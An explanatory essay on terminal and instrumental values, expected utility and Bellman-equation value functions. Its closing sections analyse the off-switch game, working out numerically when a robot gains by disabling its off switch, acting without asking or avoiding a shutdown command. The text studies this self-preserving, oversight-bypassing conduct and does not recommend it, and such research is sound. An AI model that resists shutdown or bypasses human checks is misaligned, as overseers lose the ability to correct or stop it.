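# Instrumental convergence and how instrumental values arise in goal-directed agents

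## Means, ends and expected utility

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions based on the results it expects, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is about artificial intelligence. The claim rests on a distinction that applies to any planner, between what an agent wants for its own sake and what it wants because it leads to something else.

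Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the distinction with a shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away. They need to drive there, and they need their keys to get into the car, so they put the keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, so they take the keys out and phone for a chocolate pizza. They still want chocolate, but they no longer want the keys, the car or the drive, because they wanted those only as a way to get it.

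Chocolate here has terminal value, meaning that the person values it for its own sake. Bostrom's term for a terminal value is "final goal." The keys have instrumental value, meaning that the person values them for what they are expected to lead to. According to Arbital's reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, someone who enjoys eating chocolate does not derive that preference from beliefs about what eating it will cause later. One thing can have both kinds of value. Humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival, as Bostrom notes, and survival is also useful for nearly everything else they want.

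The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out an old argument that there must be terminal values. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something that is just good, with no further reason. If everything derived its value from something further along the chain, nothing would have any value. Philosophers usually make this argument about what is good, but this section applies it to what an agent in fact values, which may be trivial or vile. One of Bostrom's imaginary machines, for example, cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

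English does little to distinguish terminal values from instrumental ones. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Instead of relying on English, Yudkowsky writes down a very simple decision system in which nobody can confuse the two.

### A decision system with four elements

Suppose that the sister has a dangerous pneumonia. The system needs only:

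- the possible outcomes: she lives, or she dies;
- the possible actions: give penicillin, or do not;
- a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good the agent finds it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a probability of each outcome given each action: with penicillin, 0.9 that she lives and 0.1 that she dies; without it, 0.3 and 0.7.

The probabilities form a small world model, which is the agent's beliefs about which actions and events lead to which others, expressed as probabilities. The agent compares actions by calculating the expected utility of each one, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability given the action.

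EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome), summing over all outcomes

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it gives the penicillin.

The 1 and the 0 are nearly arbitrary when there are only two outcomes, since utilities of 70 and −5 would produce the same choice. With three outcomes, the gaps between the numbers start to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8,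 their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. A utility function therefore has to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

Gambles can show how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this method works for any agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions, one of which is that the preferences never run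 in a circle. Such an agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected utility of some utility function. Contemporary decision theorists therefore mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, which need not correspond to pleasure or any other feeling. Real people often break the conditions, so the theory works better as a standard for choosing than as a description of how people choose.

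Yudkowsky offers his system as a sketch and says it is not an efficient way to make decisions. Most plans have many steps. Each "action" in the formalism can stand for a whole sequence of acts, but with ten options at each of ten steps there are already ten billion sequences to compare. Agents also learn as they act, as the shopper did from the radio, so a fixed sequence is often the wrong choice. They need a policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, such as driving to the supermarket unless the chocolate there is gone, and ordering a pizza if it is. A policy has an expected utility just as a single action does.

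### Why utility and expected utility are different things

In the penicillin case, the outcome has a utility of 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. The 0.9 is the expected utility of the act of giving penicillin, and it depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what the agent cares about. Yudkowsky remarks that utility and expected utility are different quantities even though both are numbers, just as wind speed and temperature are. He compares them to two data types in a programming language that does not allow one to be converted into the other.

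A familiar argument about human selfishness depends on confusing means with ends. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, so a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, which leaves them with no pleasant beliefs. The philosopher answers that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others, because she felt the decision was important.

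The original claim was about the mother's utility function, namely that it ranks only states of her own mind. The answer instead concerns the expected utility of her action, and shows only that this action scored highest. By the system's own rule, that is true of every choice by every agent, including one whose utility function ignores its own state of mind, so it gives no evidence about which outcomes the mother cared about.

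The mother can want her son himself to be alive, even though she has to imagine him alive in order to act for him. Inferring that what she wants must be in her head because the imagining is there is a subtler version of the same mistake. If she wanted only to believe that he was safe, a convincing lie would satisfy her as well as a rescue. Her utility function takes an imagined future as its input, and that future can be one in which her son is alive and she is not there to know it.

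Philosophers made much the same point long before anyone put it in terms of data types. Joseph Butler objected in 1726 that a desire can be one's own without being a desire for one's own benefit. Bernard Williams later distinguished wanting one's desire to be satisfied from wanting one's own satisfaction, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses this distinction against the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants. If that were enough to make an act selfish, the two acts would be equally selfish, and the word would no longer distinguish them.

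None of this refutes egoism itself. In one story, Abraham Lincoln stopped to save some drowning piglets and explained that he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. His explanation is a claim about which outcome he valued, so it commits no type error and could be true. An egoist could likewise propose that the mother foresaw a grief worse than death. Such claims need evidence, and the existing evidence mostly goes against egoism as a general account of human motivation. For example, when the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people who felt strong empathy for someone in need an easy way to end their own discomfort without helping, they helped no less than people without one.

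### The sister and the black hole

Yudkowsky's first definition of terminal values, which he gives before the formal system, is too strict. It says that terminal values are desirable whatever their further consequences. But if saving his sister with penicillin would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he writes, he would weep and not give it to her. The definition therefore implies that her life was never a terminal value for him, since his wish to save it depends on what happens next. That implication is wrong, because nobody's reason for saving a sister is a belief that no black hole will follow.

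The formal system avoids this problem because its outcomes are complete. It treats "she recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" as separate outcomes, instead of treating "she recovers" as an outcome by itself. To use invented numbers, suppose the first outcome is worth 1, her death with the Earth intact is worth 0, and losing the Earth subtracts a million from either. If her recovery triggers the black hole and the probabilities of recovery stay the same, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−999,999), or about −900,000. Withholding it has an expected utility of about −300,000, so the brother withholds it. He still values her life terminally, since her recovery adds 1 in any comparison where the fate of the Earth is the same on both sides, but in this case the loss of the Earth outweighs it.

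A terminal value counts directly in the utility of a whole outcome, though other values can outweigh it. Arbital's entry points out that an agent can add up the terminal goods in a history of the world, but that adding up instrumental values counts the same good more than once. The keys, the open car door and the drive may each be worth nearly a whole bar of chocolate to the shopper, but they all lead to the same bar.

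A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay raised a harder objection, that all value may really be instrumental. The reader's analogy was a chess program, which looks some moves ahead, scores the positions where it stops, and works backwards. Those positions are "terminal" only because the search ended there. For humans the game never ends, so perhaps a terminal value is only the point at which someone stopped calculating. Another reader's reply seems to me right in substance. In chess, only the win, the loss and the draw have terminal value, and the score of a midgame position is an estimate of which of them is coming. The program's stopping point depends on the limits of its search, so it doesn't determine what the program prefers, which is what makes a value terminal.

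The objection does describe how people manage in practice. They rank only the parts of a future that they have learned to check. A third reader, J Thomas, admitted that before giving his sister penicillin he would think about its cost and her allergies, but would ignore the traces that pass through her into the sewers and breed resistant bacteria.

### Reasons and coherence

Philosophers use the term "instrumental rationality" for adopting suitable means to one's ends. They ask both whether a person has a reason to take a particular means and whether her intention to take it fits her desires and beliefs. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a woman who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, when it actually holds petrol. If reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix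 it with tonic and drink it, but her intention to do so fits perfectly with her desire and her belief.

The usual view is that a reason to reach an end is also a reason to take the steps that lead there. This is difficult to state exactly. Suppose there is reason to improve a college's policy, and the only way is to kill the old don who vetoes every change. Many people will deny that this gives anyone even a weak reason to kill him. In another example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. It is unclear how much of his reason to write the review carries over to accepting the commission.

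Coherence depends on how an agent's attitudes fit together. Someone who intends an end, believes that she will reach it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend the means is incoherent. Many philosophers add that she may resolve this by giving up the end, revising the belief, or intending the means. A ruler who thinks he can keep power only by killing his rival is not obliged to kill him, because he can give up power instead.

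Expected utility is mainly a standard of coherence. The calculation takes the agent's utilities and probabilities as they are, even in the petrol case. It needs no special rules for the two awkward cases, because the outcome includes the don's death and the probabilities reflect Procrastinate's laziness. The entry on decision theory leaves open whether every consistent set of preferences amounts to preferring the means to one's ends, although the theorems make it look that way. Coherence is the more useful notion for predicting what an agent will do, and Bostrom accordingly uses "intelligence" for something close to skill in prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the ends are.

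In the four-element system, actions lead straight to outcomes, without intermediate steps like the keys, car and road in the shopping trip, so nothing in it has instrumental value. Where do instrumental values come from? Do agents with different terminal values end up sharing them, as Bostrom claims? And since agents often reuse values they worked out earlier, when does doing so lead to mistakes?

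## How a utility function and a world model give rise to instrumental values

The four-element system leaves out everything between an action and its outcome, so it doesn't represent instrumental values. But *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of an agent working out how likely a thrown rock is to knock an apple off a branch. To do this, the agent has to represent how one event leads to another. Once its world model contains these intermediate events, they can have instrumental value.

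Instrumental values depend on a regularity, namely that some state of affairs B tends to lead to a desired result C however B came about. Being at the supermarket with money tends to lead to having chocolate, whether the shopper drove, cycled or took the bus. In symbols, P(C | B, A) is about the same as P(C | B) for every action A that could bring B about. An agent can then plan in two stages, first finding a B that leads to C and then an A that leads to B. With ten ways of reaching the shop and ten ways of buying chocolate there, it compares ten options twice instead of a hundred combinations. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value purely as an aid to efficient planning, which an agent should discard wherever the regularity is missing.

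Golf illustrates the backward calculation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use it in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes still needed. A ball in the hole has a value of 0. A ball anywhere on the green has a value of −1, because they assume one putt will sink it. A ball off the green but within putting range of it has a value of −2, and so on back to the tee, which is six putts from the hole and has a value of −6. Each position's value can be calculated by looking one stroke ahead to a position whose value is already known, without examining a whole six-stroke plan.

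### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The golf hole is a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each one, the probability of each next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step (−1 per stroke in golf). The probabilities are the agent's world model, and the rewards express its terminal values, because the utility of a whole history is the sum of the rewards in it.

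Sutton and Barto regard the condition that only the present state matters as a restriction on how one describes states. Suppose the shopper could arrive at the supermarket either with her money or after spending it all on a taxi. "At the supermarket" is then too coarse a description, and the model needs one state with money and another without. When the states include everything about the past that affects the future, Yudkowsky's regularity holds for all of them.

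The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over all next states s′

- s is the present state, and V(s) is the expected utility of being in it if the agent acts as well as possible from then on;
- a is an action available in s, and "max" means that the agent takes the action with the highest total;
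- s′ is a possible next state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it from s by action a;
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step;
- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, with γ = 1 counting them in full.

V is called the value function. When a task has an end, the agent computes V by starting from the final states, where V is 0 because no more reward can come, and working backward. With ten options and only ten possible states at each of ten steps, it has to evaluate at most a thousand state-and-option pairs, instead of ten billion sequences of options. Once it has V, it can choose well by looking one step ahead.

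The instrumental value of a thing X, provided that having X earns no reward by itself, is the difference X makes to V:

instrumental value of X = V(state with X) − V(same state without X)

A golfer with a driver as well as a putter can get from the tee to the hole in two drives and a putt. This raises the value of the tee from −6 to −3, so the driver is worth three strokes at the tee and nothing on the green.

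### What the keys are worth

Suppose the shopper cares only about chocolate, which is worth 1, and that γ = 1. If she has her keys, she can drive, and the car reaches the shop with probability 0.9. The shop has chocolate with probability 0.8. She can also walk to a kiosk, where her chance of getting chocolate is 0.3. She can still go to the kiosk if the car fails, but not once she reaches the shop.

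| State | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At the shop | Look for chocolate | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| At home, car has failed | Walk to the kiosk | 0.3 |
| At home with keys | Drive | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
| At home without keys | Walk to the kiosk | 0.3 |

With the keys she can walk, which gives her 0.3, or drive, which gives her 0.75, so she drives. The keys are worth 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

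We can also get this number from the value of being at the shop. Being there is worth 0.5 more than being at home with no way to drive, and the keys give her a 0.9 chance of getting there, so they are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The keys get their value from the shop, which gets its value from the chocolate.

The keys add 0.45 to the shopper's chance, raising it from 0.3 to 0.75. If the kiosk were as reliable as the shop, with a chance of 0.8, she would have 0.8 without the keys and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8 with them. The keys would then be worth nothing, though they would still start the car. They would also be worth nothing if she heard that the shop was empty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise defines an action's instrumental value by comparing it with a particular alternative, using the same starting point, the same model of the environment and the same rule for what the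 agent does next. In the shopper's case that rule is "do as well as possible from here," so she drives if she has the keys and walks if she doesn't.

Some tasks have no last step to work back from. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty drink cans and has either a high or a low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns 1, recharging earns nothing, and a rescue after the battery runs flat costs 3. To put invented numbers on this, let searching collect two cans on average and waiting one. Each search has an even chance of taking a high battery to low, or a low one to flat, and γ is 0.9. The best policy turns out to be searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low, which gives two equations:

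V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0.9 × V(high)

Solving the equations gives a value of about 13.8 for a high charge and 12.4 for a low one. A high charge is worth about 1.4 cans more to the robot, so it will give up a turn of collecting to recharge, even though its rewards include nothing for electricity.

### Why the values of keys, car and shop do not add up

The car and the shop have instrumental values too. If someone steals the car and leaves the keys, the shopper has to walk, and her expected utility falls from 0.75 to 0.3. Her expected utility falls by the same amount if the shop closes down. By the definition above, the keys, the car and the shop each have an instrumental value of 0.45.

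The three together are worth 0.45, the same as any one of them, because she needs all of them for the same trip. If she lost all three, she would still have the kiosk and her 0.3. Adding their separate values gives 1.35, which is more than the chocolate is worth even if she is certain to get it, because the sum counts the same improvement in her chance of getting one bar three times.

Adding up the values of individual items can also underestimate their combined value. If the shopper has a spare set of keys, losing one set doesn't change her expected utility, so each set on its own is worth 0, but losing both lowers her expected utility by 0.45.

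The value of the keys depends on the car, the shop and the kiosk, so Arbital calls instrumental value a "nonlocal" property of an event. To work out the value of a collection of means, an agent has to compare having the whole collection with having none of it.

### Why no separate desire for keys is needed

The shopper's utility function includes only chocolate, and this is enough to make her pick up the keys. People tend to lose sight of this in more abstract examples. An agent that cared only about its inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well its genes spread through later generations) would eat, because it would expect starvation to end its reproduction. Yet Yudkowsky mentions the argument that such an agent would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. He adds that the people who make this argument open car doors without having a terminal value for opening them.

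If the shopper wanted keys for their own sake, she would also behave differently. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* describes a cook who needs cocoa powder for a cake but won't smash the eggs in the rush to get it, because the cake needs eggs too. The value function accounts for such conflicts without an extra rule. Suppose the shopper has lost her keys, and a locksmith offers her a new set for all her money. With keys and no money she can't buy chocolate anywhere, so that state has a value of 0, and she does better to keep her money and walk to the kiosk. If she also gave keys a terminal value of more than 0.3, she would pay the locksmith.

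Designers sometimes build this mistake into artificial agents by rewarding a useful step to speed up learning. It can also happen when a program infers a reward function from people's choices. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that utility only measures preference, so treating it as a reward function confuses these two explanations.

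Marklund and colleagues use a three-state process to show how badly this can go. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to move to a means, where it can stay indefinitely at a reward of −1 per step. From the means it can move to the end, which earns a large reward and sends it back to the common state. If the end earns 20 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success, an agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly sets the reward at the means to 1 instead of −1, a round appears to earn 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means for good, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

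They prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value has this effect in the three-state process, if the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to return to. The theorem covers only that process, but they expect trouble wherever an agent can repeat the means easily and the end only seldom. In one of their examples, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In an older experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it.

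Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which reward bonuses never change the best policy. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and the agent receives the difference in potential whenever it moves from one state to another. With γ = 1, picking up the keys might earn 0.45, but putting them down again would lose 0.45, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two actions. Any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some environments. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. A designer who knows that keys are useful can therefore put that knowledge into the agent's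 initial estimates instead of changing the rewards.

Humans do have a separate desire for food. Marklund and colleagues mention a common explanation, that evolution built in rewards for some means because this speeds up learning. *Terminal Value*, by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, likewise describes survival, friendship and curiosity as things that once served genetic fitness and that people now value for their own sake. An agent that can trace consequences far enough ahead doesn't need such desires, but they may well help one that can't.

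### Instrumental values that nobody wrote down

So far the probabilities have been given, but an agent can also estimate them from experience. Imagine a household robot whose designer gave it a single reward, 1 for bringing home chocolate. The robot tries different actions and records the results. In 100 drives it reaches the shop 90 times, and it finds chocolate on 72 of those visits. In 100 walks to the kiosk it gets chocolate 30 times. It therefore estimates the probabilities as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. When it solves the Bellman equation with these estimates, it assigns the keys a value of 0.45, although the designer specified nothing about keys and may not even have known that the car needed them.

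*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that AI agents learn their world models in training and that engineers don't write them by hand. Someone who reads such an agent's reward function will therefore not find its instrumental values there, because they depend just as much on what the agent has learned. (An agent can also learn values directly from the results that followed each state, without a world model.)

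Many agents have no component designed as a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve long sequences of goals must still have learned one, defined as any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers these probabilities from the agent's policy alone. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is closer to perfect performance or can manage longer sequences. With long enough sequences, the algorithm works even for an agent that usually fails. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* explains, covers only decisions without a chain of consequences, so it would not apply to a case like the keys. The newer theorem implies that the policy contains the information needed for the backward calculation, but the agent may never perform that calculation,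 since training could have given it the right actions directly.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for the results of such a calculation in the preferences of language models. It used 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, the first starting state might lead to the good end state 70% of the time and the second 20%. If a model gives the good end state a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, it should give the starting states 0.7 and 0.2. The experiment measured how far each model's utilities were from the best-fitting value function and found a closer fit in more capable models. This is evidence that the models' preferences among situations have the structure of instrumental values, though a model could have learned them from human writing without calculating anything.

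## Why instrumental values change when beliefs change

The shopper's keys were worth 0.45 because she believed that the shop had chocolate with probability 0.8. Call that probability p and keep everything else the same. Driving then gives her a chance of 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.3 of getting chocolate, and walking to the kiosk gives her 0.3. She never has to use the keys, so they can't be worth less than nothing:

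instrumental value of the keys = max(0, 0.9p − 0.27)

If she is sure the shop has chocolate, the keys are worth 0.63. Their value falls as p falls and reaches zero at p = 0.3, where the shop is no better than the kiosk. Her utility function stays the same, even when news like the earthquake report sends p to 0.

According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, instrumental value depends strictly on beliefs about facts when the utility function is fixed. If the brother in the penicillin example believed that penicillin causes pneumonia and that withholding it cures the disease, the two sets of probabilities would be swapped. Giving penicillin would then have an expected utility of 0.3, and withholding it 0.9, so he would try to keep penicillin away from his sister to save her life.

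### False beliefs and badly learned models

An agent calculates instrumental values from its world model, whether or not that model is accurate. If the shop has chocolate with probability 0.8 but the shopper believes the probability is 0.2, she sees no value in the keys and walks to the kiosk. Her chance of getting chocolate is then 0.3 instead of 0.75. If she believes the probability is 0.8 but the shop has no chocolate, she drives, and her actual chance is 0.03, because she gets chocolate only if the car fails and she walks to the kiosk.

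Some mistaken beliefs do no harm. If she believes the probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.8, she values the keys at 0.18 instead of 0.45, but she still drives. The mistake would hurt her only in a different choice, such as whether to trade the keys for something that adds 0.3 to her chance of success. She would accept the trade, even though the keys add 0.45.

Agents that learn from experience can get stuck with a false belief. If the household robot makes its first five drives on Sundays, when the shop is shut, it estimates p as 0, stops using the keys and walks to the kiosk instead. It never returns to the shop, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. If it had started with too high an estimate, it would have kept driving and soon noticed the empty shelves. An agent is therefore more likely to keep a belief that undervalues a means than one that overvalues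 it, unless it sometimes tries options that look worse.

### The value of finding out

Suppose the shopper can phone the shop before she leaves. With probability 0.8 she learns that it has chocolate. She then drives, and her chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. With probability 0.2 she learns that it has none, and she walks to the kiosk for a chance of 0.3. Before she picks up the phone, her expected utility is therefore

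0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.804

Without the call, her expected utility was 0.75, so the call is worth 0.054. The call helps only when the shop is empty and it saves her a useless drive. If she had no keys, the call would be worth nothing, because she would walk whatever she heard. The call would be worth most at p = 0.3, where she has no reason to favour either option, and it would raise her expected utility from 0.3 to 0.489.

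Information therefore has instrumental value even for an agent that places no terminal value on knowledge. It also affects the value of other things. Once she can phone, the keys are worth more than before (0.804 − 0.3 = 0.504), because she will use them only when they are likely to help.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility. In symbols, where E is one of the things the agent might learn and EU(a | E) is the expected utility of action a after learning it:

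Σ P(E) × [max over a of EU(a | E)] ≥ max over a of EU(a), summing over all possible findings E

The left side is the expected utility of learning the finding before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The inequality holds because an agent could learn the finding, ignore it, and do whatever looked best beforehand. Its expected utility, averaged over all possible findings, would equal the right side. An agent that picks the best action for each finding does at least as well, and it does better if any finding would make the original choice a mistake.

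The theorem has several assumptions, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines:

- Learning is free, so it changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities. If the shopper's call reminds the shopkeeper to take the last bar home, it wasn't free.
- The agent will learn exactly one of the possible findings.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise, which means replacing each probability with the probability given what it has learned, and that it will then choose the best action.
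- What the agent does is not correlated with which state the world is in.

Some agents violate these assumptions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information, because the worst case includes being misled by true but unrepresentative evidence. An agent that suspects it might update badly can also do better by not looking at new evidence. Neth points out that exact conditionalising is too hard to compute in many realistic problems. Even when every assumption holds, the theorem is about expected value, so a particular finding can lead the agent to a worse choice.

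The theorem applies whatever the agent values, which helps explain why *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists information among the means that people have proposed as useful for many different goals.

### When a machine would let itself be switched off

Staying in operation is another thing that helps an agent achieve many goals, and its value also depends on the agent's beliefs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the usual argument for staying in operation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would nevertheless leave its off switch alone.

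In their model, a robot's only terminal value is the utility of a human, but it is unsure what she wants. It is considering an act that has utility U for her, and it has three options:

- do the act at once, bypassing her, for a utility of U;
- switch itself off, for a utility of 0;
- defer, by proposing the act and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the act when it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Disabling the switch would therefore lower the robot's expected utility by 4.

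Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human allows exactly those acts that don't harm her. It is strictly better if the robot thinks there is any chance that the act is good and any chance that it is bad. The gain over the next best option is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

where E[ ] stands for the average of what is in the brackets. In the example the two amounts are 6, the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and 4, the harm it would risk by acting at once. They compare the reasoning to Good's theorem, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative. A robot that is 99% sure of +10 still prefers to defer, but the gain has shrunk to 9.9 − 9.8 = 0.1.

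Now suppose the robot is certain that the act is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten. Deferring is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so disabling the switch is now worth 1 to the robot. Its terminal value is still the human's utility, and only its beliefs about her have changed. If a robot is certain about U, deferring is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes should not defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

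Most cases combine an uncertain robot with a fallible human. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot's belief about U instead follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

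Δ = σ² × E[r] − |μ| × P(C)

Here r is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the act rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her decisions had no connection with U, the first term would be zero, and the robot would learn nothing about U from being switched off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

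Designers can make a robot more willing to defer by making it extremely uncertain, but this also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The loss from any further uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch game

Neth argues that deferring is different from learning. In his example, a machine called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, because she is lying, deceiving herself or hard to hear, Rob does better to book without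 asking. At 2%, he would book even if he heard her say no. Good's theorem still holds, since hearing her answer does him no harm. Deferring leaves him worse off because he can no longer listen to her answer and then decide for himself.

One reply is that a machine shouldn't obey a person whose answers are unreliable. Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally given his own beliefs, but points out that this reply works only if Rob's starting beliefs about Alice are sensible. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, but specifying the right starting beliefs about those values may be just as hard.

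*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with a programming error in a part of its model that it never questions. The true utility of an act is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 depending on what the human wants, but one machine in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the faulty machine expects +54 from an act that is really worth −50. An order to shut down doesn't change its decision, because the act looks good to it under either value of θ. A hard-coded shutdown command fixes this, unless the machine finds a way to avoid situations where someone can give the command.

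The human in the original game also knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side some information that the other lacks. In their example, a human wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs of running the code:

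| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best policy for both of them, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. But if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the better-informed one can safely make the decision.

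Other limits come from the game's simplicity. It has one round, and asking doesn't reduce the human's utility. The robot that was 99% sure gained only 0.1 by deferring, so it would stop asking if each question reduced her utility by more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If there were others, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants in another way, and then decide. The basic calculation still holds, but uncertainty about human wishes can't guarantee that a machine will accept being switched off.

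### Disagreements about facts and about ends

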